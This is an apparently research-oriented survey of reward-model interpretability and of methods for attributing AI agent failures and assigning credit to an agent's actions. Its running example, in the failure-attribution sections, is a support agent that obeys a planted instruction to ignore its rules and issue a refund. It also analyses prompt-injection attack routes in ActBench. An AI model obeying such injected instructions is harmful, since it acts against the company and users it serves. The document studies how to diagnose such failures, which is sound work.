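On this evidence, the size of a part's contribution says nothing useful about its patching effect, and in Skywork the parts with large contributions tend to have small effects. The helpfulness pair in Skywork shows the pattern most clearly:

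| Part of Skywork | Contribution | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, last layer | 5.60 | near zero |
| MLP, second-to-last layer | 1.90 | near zero |
| MLP, third-to-last layer | 0.91 | near zero |
| MLP, first layer | unremarkable | 30.31 |
| MLP, second layer | unremarkable | 11.53 |
| Attention, first layer | unremarkable | 6.09 |

Each of the six correlations comes from a single pair of responses, the first in its category. The p-value of 0.0002 for helpfulness in Skywork covers the 64 parts within that pair, so it can't show whether another pair would give a similar result. Nadaf acknowledges this limitation but considers the overall conclusion robust because six combinations of model and category give results in the same direction. On the library's PyPI download page (*reward-lens*), Nadaf describes the correlations as "never positive". That is true of the two means, but two of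 the six correlations are positive.

The evidence about contributions alone is much broader. In each of the three categories, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in both models. The imbalance is probably due to computing time. On Nadaf's hardware, calculating the contributions for one pair took about 10 seconds, while patching all 64 parts took about 30 minutes.

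### Can parallel paths compensate?

Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy. Removing late MLPs has little effect "because parallel paths compensate", but nothing later in the model can make up for damage to the early layers.

Language models do compensate in this way. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads and found that later parts of the model often made up for some of the loss. In one mechanism, later neurons partly cancel what an earlier head wrote. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

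This could explain the weak effects of the MLPs in the second- and third-to-last layers, since other parts come after them. It can't explain the result for the last MLP, because every other part has already added its output by then and can't respond to a change in the last MLP's output. Even if a parallel path supplies the same information, its contribution is already in the sum, so taking 5.60 out of the sum lowers it by 5.60.

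When the last MLP is removed, only the rescaling can still change. Suppose one part adds (3, 0), the last MLP adds (0, 4), the model divides the total by its length, and the weights are (5, 5). The total (3, 4) has length 5, so the contributions are 3 and 4 and the score is 7. Without the MLP, the length is 3, so the other part's contribution rises to 5 and the score falls by 2 instead of by the MLP's contribution of 4.

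Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect offsets 30% of an attention head's direct contribution on average, and they note that it also occurs with the type of rescaling that Llama models use. If it offset the same share of the contribution from Skywork's last MLP, a drop of about 3.9 would remain. Nadaf replaced the MLP's output with another output instead of deleting it, which should change the length of the total less. The rescaling is therefore unlikely to reduce an effect of 5.60 to almost nothing.

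There may be a simpler explanation, because Nadaf's paper doesn't make clear whether 5.60 is the last MLP's contribution to the preferred response or the difference between its contributions to the two responses. If 5.60 is the contribution to the preferred response alone, and the MLP contributes about as much to the rejected response, a swap would change little. The two numbers would then not conflict, because the contribution compares the MLP with no MLP, while the patch compares it with the same MLP in another run.

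### Responses of different lengths

The appendix to Nadaf's paper suggests another explanation. Two responses usually differ in length, and the library copies activations only along the length they share. Nadaf considers this the right choice for responses to the same prompt. But the reward model calculates its score from the last token, and what happens there depends on which response is longer:

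- If the preferred response is longer, its last token lies beyond the shared length and keeps its original activation. For the last MLP, only the output at that token enters the score, so the patching effect is exactly zero, whatever the MLP contributes.
- If the preferred response is shorter, its last token gets an activation from somewhere in the middle of the rejected response. The patch then compares the end of one response with an unrelated word in the other.

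A longer preferred response would also explain the rest of the pattern. A swap at earlier tokens can affect the last token only through the attention of later layers. One such layer follows the second-to-last MLP, and 31 follow the first. Swaps in early layers would therefore tend to have larger effects even if the late MLPs were just as important. Nadaf does not report the lengths of the responses, but a near-zero effect for the last MLP is what we would expect if its output at the last token was never swapped.

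The score change of 30.31 from swapping the first MLP also looks suspicious, because it is almost five times the average gap of 6.4 between preferred and rejected responses in Skywork's helpfulness pairs. In Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), patching effects typically lie between 0 and 1 times the gap. Their recommended method replaces a few key words with similar ones and keeps the number of tokens the same, so each position has a counterpart in the other run.

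Two free-form responses have different words at nearly every position, and the first MLP's output depends heavily on the word at its own position. After the swap, the running total may combine the embedding of "energy" with the MLP's output for "the". The effect of 30.31 may therefore measure how much mismatched words disrupt the model, not how it distinguishes a helpful response from an unhelpful one. Zhang and Nanda also note that the first MLP has a large influence on GPT-2's output regardless of the task, and leave it out of their analysis.

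If the swaps missed or mismatched the last token, the negative correlations result from a fault in the comparison and are not evidence of redundancy in reward models. Nadaf's practical advice to test causal claims by patching would still be sound, because a part's contribution leaves out its effects through later layers and so can't in general predict the effect of a swap. But we would not know how much contributions and swap effects disagree in these two models, or whether their correlation is negative.

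### An experiment that would decide

The quickest check is to compare the lengths of the two responses and look at the patching effects for the last layer. If the effects for its attention and its MLP are both exactly zero, the last token was not swapped.

A better test would swap the last MLP's output only at the last token, from the end of one response to the end of the other, while holding the scale fixed. The change in the score must then equal the difference between the two contributions, so a mismatch would mean there is a mistake in the code. If they match, the near-zero effect in the original study came from how the swap was done or from comparing two different quantities. At the speed Nadaf reports, patching the last MLP in 200 pairs would take less than two hours.

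To test whether the other layers compensate, researchers would need pairs of answers that differ only in the words that matter. The library's download page has a suitable pair, which answers "What is 2+2?" with "2+2 equals 4." and "2+2 equals 5." For each part of the model, they could swap the activation once with later parts free to respond and once with later parts frozen at their original values. If the effect is close to the part's contribution when later parts are frozen but much smaller when they are free, later parts do compensate. Repeating the swaps in the other direction would show which parts are enough to raise the wrong answer's score.

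### Adding a concept to the last layer

Nadaf also tested whether the two reward models respond to concepts such as agreement, confidence and hedging. For each concept, Nadaf extracted a steering vector from pairs of examples with and without the concept, scaled the vector to length 1, and added it to the last token's activation at strengths from −2 to 2. In Skywork, the score rose almost perfectly linearly with strength, which Nadaf calls a strong signal that the model represents the concept as a direction.

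By default, however, the library extracts and adds the vector at the final layer, where only the rescaling and the weighted sum are still to come. A small push there produces a nearly straight line for any vector, including a random one. Its slope depends only on the vector's alignment with the weights w, measured by cosine similarity. The results for Skywork fit this:

| Concept | Alignment with w | Slope | Slope ÷ alignment |
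|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.9 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.8 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.9 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.9 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.9 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.9 |

The slopes measure local sensitivity. Because the response is linear, they also predict the effect of adding more of the vector, as long as the amount added is small enough that the scale hardly changes. But they contain almost no information beyond the alignments.

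The alignments are larger than chance would produce, since a random vector with 4,096 numbers would typically have an alignment of about 0.016. But the vector is the average difference in final activations between examples with the concept and examples without it, and multiplying a final activation by w gives its score. Apart from the rescaling, a positive alignment therefore means only that the examples with the concept scored higher on average. The vector, like any steering vector, also includes whatever else consistently differs between the two sets of examples.

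This may be why confidence and hedging both appear to raise the score, although they are nearly opposites. In a separate test with edited text, Skywork gave lower scores to the more confident and the longer versions of a response, even though adding the vectors for confidence and verbosity raised its scores. The test used only two pairs for confidence and three for length, too few to establish what Skywork rewards, but it does show that a vector's name doesn't reliably predict how the reward model will score text with that property.

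Even a direction that captured agreement perfectly would not show that Skywork relies on agreement when it compares ordinary responses. Those responses might hardly differ along that direction, or other differences might decide which one scores higher. To find out, researchers would have to remove the direction from the activations of ordinary responses, count how many preferences reverse, and compare the result with the effect of removing random directions.

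## Which step made an agent fail?

Researchers can test a reward model by editing one response or swapping one activation and then scoring the response again. An AI agent's run is harder to test because each action affects what the agent sees and does next. The agent's policy, the rule for choosing its next action, is usually a language model that chooses partly at random, so a second run from the same point may end differently even if nobody changes anything.

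*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The developer has the trajectory (the full record of the run) and wants to know which step to fix. Issuing the refund cost the company money, but Shah argues that blaming this step is a mistake because it only carried out the decision made in the previous step.

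### The earliest correction that would save the run

The most common definition comes from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, state it formally. A step is a decisive error if correcting it, and letting the run continue from there, would turn failure into success. Several steps may qualify, so the benchmark takes the earliest:

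decisive step = min { i : the run succeeds if step i is corrected }.

This question is about which steps were necessary for the failure. There can be several, because many failures require a series of actions, and preventing any one of them prevents the failure. The company keeps its money if the agent decides against the refund, or if it decides to give one but stops before issuing it. The definition picks the decision because it comes first, so being picked doesn't show that the decision mattered more than issuing the refund.

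In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) use a different convention, which gives a different answer. They look for the earliest action after which the agent can no longer reach the correct final state. If nobody can reverse the refund, issuing the refund is that action.

Many failures have no such action. Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failed runs of agents that served simulated airline and shop customers, and found such an action in only 66 of them. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have finished the task. For those runs, the label by convention marks the point where the agent gave up.

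The Who&When definition may also identify no decisive step when a failure is overdetermined. For example, a run might contain two mistakes that would each spoil the task, and the agent would make the later one even if the earlier one were corrected. Correcting either mistake alone would then not prevent the failure.

### Judges that read the transcript

Most methods ask a language model judge to read the trajectory and name the step that made the agent fail. According to Shah, the best of them found the exact step on Who&When only about 14% of the time. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods with three recent models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max). The paper's own method, also called DeFA, first maps how information passes between steps. The table shows how often each method found the exact step, as a range across the three models.

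| Method | Who&When | Who&When Pro (300 text runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the whole transcript at once | 14.7–17.9% | 68.3–71.7% |
| Judge goes through it step by step | 22.3–27.2% | 66.0–71.7% |
| DeFA | 48.9–52.7% | 76.3–80.3% |

Newer models have hardly improved the simplest method on Who&When, but its answers are often close to the labelled step. It came within one step in about 46% of runs and within three steps in 61–73%, compared with 69–72% for DeFA. Much of the difference between methods therefore comes from how they choose between neighbouring steps, such as deciding to give a refund and issuing it.

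These scores measure agreement with the Who&When labels, which experts chose by judgement. DeFA and the method of Liao and colleagues also rely on judgement. In the last stage of Liao and colleagues' method, which they call "counterfactual verification", a language model assesses whether a correction would have worked, without rerunning the agent.

The labels in *Who&When Pro*, a July 2026 benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, come from actual runs. Its developers exactly replayed the start of a successful run, inserted an error and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only errors that turned success into failure. *AgenTracer* had earlier produced labels by replaying runs and inserting faults.

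This is better evidence than an expert's opinion, but the agent may still have failed by chance, because it also makes new choices after the error. Suppose half of the inserted errors are fatal, half are harmless, and the agent fails 20% of the time anyway. Out of 100 attempts, 50 would fail because of the error and 10 would fail by chance after a harmless error, so one in six of the labels would be wrong. Rerunning the agent from the same point without the error would show how large this problem is.

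Inserted errors may also be easier to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined the two agent systems in Who&When Pro that record the agent's reasoning. Together, they account for more than half of its text runs. A simple word-based classifier that read each step's reasoning on its own found the error in 100% of runs from ALFAgent and 95% of runs from the other system. In ALFAgent, the recorded reasoning also stops right after the inserted error.

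Judges without special training don't seem to use these clues. Three of them found 56–59% of the ALFAgent errors, and adding more reasoning after the error lowered their scores by at most 9 percentage points. Judges that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored 99.7–100% but lost 31 to 99 points when the reasoning no longer stopped at the error. They had learned to find where the reasoning ends, which would not help a developer locate the error in a real failure.

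Labels can favour a position too. In the data that Naagarajan and Streif studied, always naming the last step was correct 67–96% of the time. On the failures where replay could confirm a decisive step, this rule did little better than chance.

### Redrawing one step

Shah's software reruns the agent instead of asking a judge. To test a step, it keeps all earlier actions the same, has the same policy choose that step again, and lets the agent continue to the end. It repeats this many times and calculates the share of runs that end in harm. The step's effect is 1 minus that share, because the observed run ended in harm.

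Suppose that the refund agent follows the planted instruction 30% of the time and that, once it has decided on a refund, it always issues it. The results would be as follows:

| Step redrawn | Share of runs with harm | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Decide on a refund | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Issue the refund | 1 | 0 |
| Confirm it | 1 | 0 |

Looking up the order has an effect of 0.70 even though it did no harm. Redrawing this step also redraws the decision, which usually goes the other way on a second try. This total effect includes every later change, so we can't identify the step at fault from its size. Sharing random draws between the reruns might isolate a step's own effect, but Shah considers this hard once the agent's conversations diverge.

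Shah picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In this example, that step is the decision, which seems right. The rule finds the last point at which another try could still have saved the run, so it's useful for deciding where to put a check.

A failure can begin before the last chance to avoid it. Suppose the agent reconsiders one time in ten when it is about to issue the refund. Issuing the refund then has an effect of 0.10, so the rule can pick the step that Shah says we shouldn't blame. The answer may also depend on how many reruns the developer does. A standard bootstrap interval for the effect includes zero if 2 of 20 reruns avoid the harm, but not if 5 of 50 do.

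The method also misses mistakes that the agent makes every time. If the agent always follows the planted instruction, redrawing any step changes nothing, so every effect is zero and the rule picks no step. The right action would have helped, but this agent never takes it on another try. Shah's software can also force a chosen action or replace what the agent reads, and removing the instruction from the message would reveal the problem.

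A successful rerun also doesn't prove that the redrawn step was at fault. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) studies failures in which software between the language model and its tools changes a command on the way. Redrawing a step led to success in 12 of 67 such cases, even though the software had changed the command. Reading the transcript, which doesn't show what the software received, was no better, since a judge blamed the language model for 97 of 102 failures. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that fuller records and an environment that can be rerun improve attribution.

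### Replacing one action

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test corrections instead of second tries. They gave 13 models the records of 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop and asked each model to replace one action per run. They then restored the shop to its state just before that action, carried out the replacement, and let the same agent continue five times. As a placebo, they did the same with the agent's original action. The score is

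success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action.

Agents succeeded 55.8% of the time with the replacements Grok 4.7 proposed and 4.5% of the time with the placebo. This gain of 51.3 points was the highest score, although none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The placebo is important because agents sometimes recover without help, as they did 27.7% of the time from steps chosen at random.

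One failed run had 44 steps and ended with a missing or incomplete email to a customer. The models proposed repairs at several points:

| Replacement | Successes with it | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Step 34: look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Step 43: send a better email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Step 34 and step 43 both look like valid places to repair the run. Five tries is a small sample, but it shows that when the policy is random, whether a run "would have succeeded" is a matter of degree. To apply the Who&When definition, somebody would have to decide whether three successes out of five make step 34 the decisive step. Canale and Soulis accept either repair, since they measure whether a correction works, not where the failure began.

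They also had models watch the runs live, without knowing how they would end, and step in at most once before an irreversible action. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol's gain was 45.2 points when it knew the run had failed and 30.6 when it watched live. The other three models that did both tasks showed no clear difference. A good score for explaining failures is therefore not enough reason to choose a model as a live monitor.

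### A failure that takes two mistakes

Suppose an agent enters a wrong refund amount 30% of the time and, independently, skips its final check 30% of the time. The company loses money only if the agent does both, as it did in the observed run.

Redrawing the amount also redraws the check, so the harm rate falls to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the check leaves the wrong amount in place, so the harm rate falls to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, but redrawing everything lowers the harm rate by only 0.91.

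Shah's software therefore also calculates Shapley values, which average how much each step adds to the harm rate over all the orders in which the steps can be considered. The harm rate is 0.09 if both steps are redrawn, 0.30 if the agent repeats one mistake and redraws the other step, and 1 if it repeats both. Each mistake adds 0.21 when it is considered first and 0.70 when it is considered second. The average is 0.455 for each mistake, and together they account for the full increase of 0.91. In a simulation with a third, irrelevant step, the software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and about 0 for the irrelevant step.

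A placebo like the one in *ReplayRCA* also gives numbers that add up. Redrawing from the amount onwards gives a harm rate of 0.09, while keeping the wrong amount and redrawing only the check gives 0.30. The amount therefore gets 0.21 and the check gets the remaining 0.70. In the refund example, the same subtraction gives the order lookup no credit. But it gives two equally necessary mistakes very different credit just because one came later. The Shapley value removes this difference by averaging over both orderings of the mistakes.

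As with the two scripts that wiped the customer records, the equal split doesn't show whether the harm needed both mistakes. The table compares this case with one where either mistake alone is enough. Again, each mistake occurs 30% of the time, and both occurred in the observed run.

| Quantity | Both mistakes needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate if both steps are redrawn | 0.09 | 0.51 |
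| Effect of redrawing from the earlier step | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Effect of redrawing the later step | 0.70 | 0 |
| Step that Shah's rule picks | the later one | the earlier one |
| Shapley values | 0.455 each | 0.245 each |
| Harm rate if only one mistake is corrected | 0 | 1 |

Shah's rule also doesn't show which case applies. When either mistake alone is enough to make the agent fail, the rule picks the earlier step, because redrawing that step gives the agent another chance to avoid both mistakes.

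The Shapley value also gives the refund agent's decision and the act of issuing the refund equal credit. If the agent repeats either step, the harm rate is 1, and if it redraws both, the rate is 0.3. Each step therefore gets half of 0.7, or 0.35, even though Shah built the software because issuing the refund only carried out the decision. To calculate these values, the software has to make the agent issue a refund even when the redrawn decision was to refuse one, which the agent in our example would never do by itself.

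### Editing the history or undoing the event

Developers often explain a failure by something in the agent's history, such as a planted instruction or an earlier error. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that such a claim needs an actual test, because someone reading a finished transcript can't tell whether something caused the failure or just occurred alongside it.

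An analysis of ActBench, a collection of attacks on AI agents, shows how counting successful attacks by route can mislead. In the tasks that could be classified, 84.9% of successful attacks reached the agent through responses from online services, and the rest through local sources such as files and the agent's memory. But 84.6% of those tasks placed the attack in a service response. The 84.9% therefore mostly reflects how the developers built the benchmark, and is little evidence that service responses are the more dangerous route.

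Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend a test in which researchers freeze a run partway, change only the history that the agent sees, and let the run continue. They might correct an earlier error in the history, insert a new one, attribute a statement to a different speaker, or replace some of the text with neutral text of the same length. They then compare the result with a continuation from the same frozen state with the history unchanged.

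Changing the history isn't the same as undoing the event, because the event may also have changed the world. Let Y(h, s) be the average outcome when the agent continues with history h in a world in state s. Without the event, these would have been h₀ and s₀. With it, they are h₁ and s₁. There are then two different effects:

- The controlled direct effect of the history is Y(h₁, s₁) − Y(h₀, s₁). It keeps the world as the event left it.
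- The total effect of the event is Y(h₁, s₁) − Y(h₀, s₀). To measure it, researchers have to restart before the event or change the history and the world together.

Suppose a developer freezes the refund agent's run just after the refund and deletes the planted instruction from the history. The money is already gone, so the deletion doesn't change the loss, and the instruction's direct effect on it is zero. The instruction may still have caused the loss. To test that, the developer would have to restart the run from a point before the agent read the message. Editing the history after the refund is the right way to test whether the instruction affected the wording of the confirmation.

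An edited history can also conflict with the actual state of the world. If the developer deletes the refund from the record but not from the company's database, the agent might issue a second refund. It would be reacting to a situation that could not have arisen in a normal run.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe experiments suggesting that both routes can matter. In a repeated social dilemma, a game in which players can cooperate or cheat, researchers replaced all but 2 of 80 recorded rounds with invented cooperative ones, and one model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. In another experiment, coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs. They fixed 58.9% when researchers restored a correct version of the code before each bug, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

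### Does the restored run match the original?

All these tests assume that researchers can restore the state a run was in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked this in a simulated environment where tool calls fail at random. They saved snapshots at 24 points and restored five copies of each. A fixed script, rather than a language model, then continued each copy, so any differences had to come from the environment.

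For every snapshot, the five copies behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 of the 24 when 20% failed. A program's random numbers come from a fixed sequence. The original run had already used part of that sequence, but the snapshots didn't record how much, so every copy started from the beginning. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position in the sequence, the copies matched the original run in all 24 cases at both failure rates.

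A researcher who compared the copies only with each other would have thought the replay was perfect. Whether such a mismatch matters depends on the claim. Researchers need an exact replay to say that this particular run would have succeeded with a different action, but to estimate how often the agent would succeed, they only need restored runs that succeed as often as the original would if repeated. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that Shah and the others who rerun agents this way have not reported how well their replays match the original runs.

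Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge that the mismatch never changed the final grade in their test, where the script retried failed calls. They did not measure whether it would change the behaviour of an agent that uses a language model. Restoring the random sequence also doesn't prove that the snapshots contain everything else that matters. Exact replay may be impossible for models that run on another company's servers. In a small check, they sent the same requests with the same seed to one such model, and the replies differed in all four comparisons.

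In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) tried to reproduce 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, by rerunning the recorded code. With the original settings, as far as they could reconstruct them, 42 runs matched on all their checks. When they reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 matched. Most of the mismatches were only in printed text, such as the expiry time of a login token. When they compared just the databases and test results, 66 runs matched with the original settings and 70 with the resets.

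Even a run that passes every check may not be a safe starting point for a counterfactual. In one case, both ways of replaying a run gave the same printed output, databases and test results, but the agent's current login token matched its first one in only one of the two copies. When Liu and Lu logged out with the current token and then tried to add a playlist with the first one, one copy accepted the request and the other refused it.

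## Assigning credit to an agent's actions during training

Developers rerun agents to train them as well as to diagnose failures. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks many times, and training makes the actions that lead to high rewards more likely. Often the only reward comes at the end of a run, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, cites a setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns on each software task. If training gives every turn the same credit, a wrong tool call at turn 3 of a failed run gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

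Credit assignment is the task of dividing the final reward among an agent's actions. Many of the resulting numbers measure how an action compares with what the agent usually does, though they can be mistaken for measures of which action caused the success.

### Value and advantage

The value of a situation s, written V(s), is the expected reward from there if the agent continues with its current policy. Once the agent takes action x, the expected reward becomes Q(s, x). The advantage of the action is the expected reward after it minus the expected reward before it:

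A(s, x) = Q(s, x) − V(s).

We have already calculated two advantages for the refund agent, using harm in place of reward. Entering the wrong amount raised the expected harm from 0.09 to 0.30, and skipping the check raised it from 0.30 to 1.

Suppose a policy chooses action a 90% of the time and always succeeds with it, and chooses action b the other 10% of the time and always fails. The value is 0.9, so the advantage of a is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the advantage of b is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. Yet compared with b, action a is both necessary and sufficient for success, because replacing a with b always turns success into failure and replacing b with a always turns failure into success.

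If the policy chooses a with probability p, the value is p and the advantage of a is 1 − p:

| Probability of a | Advantage of a | Advantage of b | Effect of switching from b to a | Slope of the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 1 | 0.0099 |

When a policy chooses between two actions, a and b, the advantage of a equals the effect of switching from b to a, multiplied by the probability of b. As the policy improves and chooses b less often, the advantage of a shrinks, even though a is just as effective as before.

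This is right for learning. Suppose that a single parameter θ controls the policy, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The success rate is p, and its slope in θ is p(1 − p), which the last column shows. To estimate this slope, training multiplies the advantage of each action the agent takes by the slope of that action's log-probability, which is 1 − p for a and −p for b. The average is

p(1 − p)(1 − p) + (1 − p)(−p)(−p) = p(1 − p),

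which is exactly the slope of the success rate. The average update is therefore a local sensitivity. It gets smaller because a policy that nearly always chooses a has little left to gain.

The advantage is misleading as a measure of responsibility. Suppose an agent sends a customer's password to strangers in 99% of its runs, and gets a reward of 0 when it does and 1 when it doesn't. The value, which is the agent's average reward, is 0.01, so sending the password has an advantage of only −0.01. An overseer who ranked actions from most to least negative advantage would put this one near the bottom of the list.

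*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) lists it as a desirable property that actions the policy would have taken anyway get less credit. This resembles Halpern's idea of adding information about what is normal, but "normal" here means what the agent usually does. An overseer would more likely want it to mean what the agent ought to do.

### Scores for runs, steps and team members

GRPO, a widely used training method, has the agent attempt the same task several times. It then gives every token in a run the same score, which is that run's reward minus the group's average. The score shows whether the run went better than the group's average, but not which actions caused the difference.

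Process reward models score each step instead. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to train one for mathematics without human labels. It samples several continuations from each step of a solution and checks how many reach the right answer. Training the language model Mistral-7B on these step scores raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on school maths questions and from 28.6% to 33.0% on harder ones.

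These scores estimate the chance of success from a given point, so they are values, not advantages. In 2024, Setlur and colleagues proposed rewarding progress, the change in the chance of success from one step to the next. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Setlur's team measures progress under a "prover" policy, which continues the solution from each point. The choice of prover matters because a step that helps a strong solver may be useless to the agent that took it.

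Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. It makes a useful search, repeats the search, and then gives a wrong answer:

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | One score for the run | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful search | 0.9 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Same search again | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

The single score penalises the useful search. Scoring by the chance of success gives the repeated search 0.9, although it added nothing. If training rewarded the agent with this score at every step, the agent could collect more reward by repeating harmless steps. Chenchen Zhang describes a method called PURE that guards against this by valuing a step according to the lowest future reward instead of the sum of future rewards. Progress doesn't have this problem, because its scores add up to the final reward minus the starting chance of success,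 here −0.5, however many harmless steps the agent adds.

If the search tool always returns the same results for the same query and the prover is the agent's own policy, progress equals the advantage. If the results vary, progress also includes the luck of getting good ones.

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two other signals, developed for teams of agents that share one reward. Difference rewards, from 2001, compare the team's reward with the reward the team would have received if one agent had taken a fixed default action. COMA, from 2018, compares the reward for an agent's action with the average reward for all the actions it might have taken, while the other agents' actions stay the same. It uses a critic, a separate model that predicts rewards, to estimate what those other actions would have earned.

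In the two-action example, the difference reward for a is 1 if the default is b and 0 if the default is a. COMA's comparison gives 0.1. All three numbers are correct, even though they assign credit to the same action in the same situation.

If the default action is to do nothing, a difference reward tests whether the agent's action was necessary. Unlike the Shapley value, it therefore distinguishes a success that needed two agents from one that either could have achieved alone.

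### Rerunning a team with a different message

In a team of language models, an action is usually a whole message, so nobody can list all the alternatives. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 works up to May 2026. Zhang found only one, C3, that explicitly estimated the counterfactual credit of individual messages. Chen and colleagues introduced C3 in March 2026.

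Their main team has two members. A "Reasoner" writes a plan for a maths problem, and an "Actor" reads the problem and the plan and writes the answer. To give a plan credit, C3 works as follows:

1. It restores the conversation to the point just before the plan.
2. It has the Reasoner write several alternative plans.
3. It lets the Actor finish the task from each plan, usually several times, and averages the rewards.
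4. It subtracts the average reward of the other plans.

A plan's credit is its average reward minus the average reward of the other plans. If the Actor succeeds in three of four tries with one plan and one of four with another, the credits are +0.5 and −0.5. The other plans come from the same policy, so their average reward estimates the value before the plan is chosen, and the credit is an unbiased estimate of the plan's advantage.

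Like other reruns, this works only if the restored record contains everything that affects the rest of the run. The teams in the experiments meet this condition because each agent reads only the problem and earlier messages.

To check C3's credits, Chen and colleagues took 100 points at which the Reasoner writes a plan, with four alternative plans at each. They ranked the plans by credit, using four continuations per plan, and compared this ranking with one from 16 fresh continuations. The average rank correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two separate rankings from 16 continuations each. A critic trained on reruns from 400 other such points reached 0.29.

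They then trained the team with each kind of credit, using the small model Qwen3-4B for both roles and a limit of 512 tokens per message. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the team averaged 82.8% with C3, 74.5% with one score for each run, and 69.3% with a critic, over five training runs. Part of the gain may come from learning to write more concisely to fit the limit, since with a limit of 2,048 tokens the team scored 88.5% before training and 89.5% after training with C3.

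The credits were much less reliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of each opening message into halves and compared the rankings from each half. The average correlation was 0.64 in the two-agent team, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. The longest chain had almost nothing to rank because it opens with a "Reader" that restates the problem, and its alternative restatements were almost equally good. The variance of their true values was 0.003, compared with 0.077 for the Reasoner's plans.

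A message can get a credit near zero even when the team needs it. Suppose only one agent can open a file, and it always passes on the contents correctly. The messages it might send are all equally good, so each has an advantage of zero, but the team would fail if we deleted the message.

Deleting a message measures the value of the agent's presence, which Chen and colleagues treat as a separate quantity. They tested deletion in a team of three at 52 points where the alternative messages differed in value. It lowered the reward by only 0.02 on average, but at individual points the reward rose or fell by an average of 0.20. Some of that variation is noise from the small number of reruns.

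### Giving both actions the same luck

Reruns are noisy because agents choose partly at random. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time after query A and 50% of the time after query B, and we compare one run with each. If the runs are independent, only the run with A succeeds in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of comparisons, and only the run with B succeeds in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. The average difference equals the true difference of 0.1, but the worse query looks better in one comparison in five.

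Now let both runs depend on the same random number u, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent succeeds with A if u is below 0.6 and with B if u is below 0.5. Only A succeeds when u is between 0.5 and 0.6, and otherwise the two runs have the same outcome. The average difference is still 0.1, but its variance falls from 0.49 to 0.09.

If X and Y are the two rewards, the variance of the difference is

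Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

Rewards from independent runs have a covariance of zero. Sharing the random draws makes the rewards rise and fall together, so the covariance term removes some of the variance.

*Look Back* (2026) mentions a 2015 training procedure that restarted a simulator and compared actions under the same random numbers. Sharing random numbers can help a lot when the environment is unpredictable. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) tested this on agents that fight simulated fires. When the two replays of a step had independent fires, the variance of the credit was 934 times larger than when they shared one, and 46.9% of the credits were negative, compared with none when the fire was shared.

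In October 2026, Surio and colleagues applied the idea to language-model agents with a method called TWICE, short for "twin-world credit estimation". Their agents answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The same query always returns the same passages, and the same answer always gets the same grade, so the only randomness comes from sampling the model's tokens.

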